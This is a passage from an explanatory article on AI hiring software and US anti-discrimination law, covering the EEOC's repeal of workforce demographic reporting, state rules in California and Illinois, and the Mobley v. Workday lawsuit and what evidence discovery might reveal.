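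In its July proposal, the agency argued that it did not need the reports to enforce the law, that the burden outweighed the benefits, and that the reports might encourage discrimination. On the last point, the agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, said that some companies had used their figures to set diversity targets and then made hiring decisions based on race or sex, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). She also said that the agency could still subpoena demographic data during an investigation.

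Kalpana Kotagal, who cast the only vote against, replied, "Erasing data won't erase discrimination. It will make it harder to prove." When the commission voted on the proposal, she also said that employers needed workforce data to assess themselves, according to Seyfarth. Karla Gilbride, a former general counsel of the agency, told NPR that the reports had helped the agency decide quickly which employers to investigate, though NPR adds that they were usually not enough to prove discrimination.

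The reports did not cover applicants, so they could not have exposed the hypothetical model on their own. But a workforce that was only one-third female might have led an investigator to request the applicant records. Investigators can subpoena those records only after someone has decided to investigate.

Employers should still have some of the evidence. Reed Smith's *What's New in U.S. Employment Reporting Requirements* explains that the July proposal left in place a general duty to keep personnel and employment records for one year, and records relevant to a discrimination charge or lawsuit until it ends. A year may be too short for an auditor to trace a model back to recruiters' much earlier decisions.

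A few states require more. California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years. The state also continues to collect workforce reports broken down by race, sex and pay, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *EEOC Votes to Scrap 60-Year-Old Workforce Demographic Reporting Requirements*. Illinois amendments in force since January 2026 require employers to give notice of certain uses of AI, prohibit its discriminatory use (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026), and forbid using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. Neither state requires employers to publish a bias audit like New York City's.

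### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known lawsuit over hiring software began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, a company whose software many employers use to handle applications. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and every employer rejected him, once less than an hour after he applied in the middle of the night.

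Workday denies this and says that its customers make the hiring decisions. It argued that it could not be liable because it was not the employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco allowed the main disparate-impact claims to continue. She reasoned that Workday could count as the employers' agent if they had delegated the job of rejecting candidates to it. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination and rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency.

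In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. The group could be large, since Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period. The age claim was brought under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, a separate law from Title VII. An audit under Local Law 144 would not help settle the age claim, because these audits need not compare age groups.

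These rulings decided who could be sued and who could join the case. They did not find that the software discriminated against anyone. To win, the applicants would have to show that the tools, and not just each employer's own choices, put older people at a disadvantage. Workday can also challenge the preliminary approval once both sides have more evidence.

Mobley's rejections can't prove the claim by themselves. If 100 employers each rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, the rate at the company in Li and colleagues' study, and their decisions were independent, about one person in 170 would be rejected by all of them. Among the millions of people who apply through Workday, many would have a record like his even if the software were fair.

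Better evidence could come from discovery, when each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other. The applicants' experts could ask for scores, selection rates for each job, the features a model uses and its training data. In the running example, the training file would show that the label was "hired" and that no adequate woman had received it. An outside auditor who could only submit test applications would not see that file.

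The public may not see the data either. Companies often ask courts to keep trade secrets confidential, and a settlement could end the case before anyone presents the data at trial. Even complete records from Workday would not show how the rejected applicants would have performed. Some will have done similar work elsewhere, and their later careers could supply part of the missing evidence. But people who choose to join a lawsuit are not a random sample of those the software rejected, so an expert would have to allow for that.
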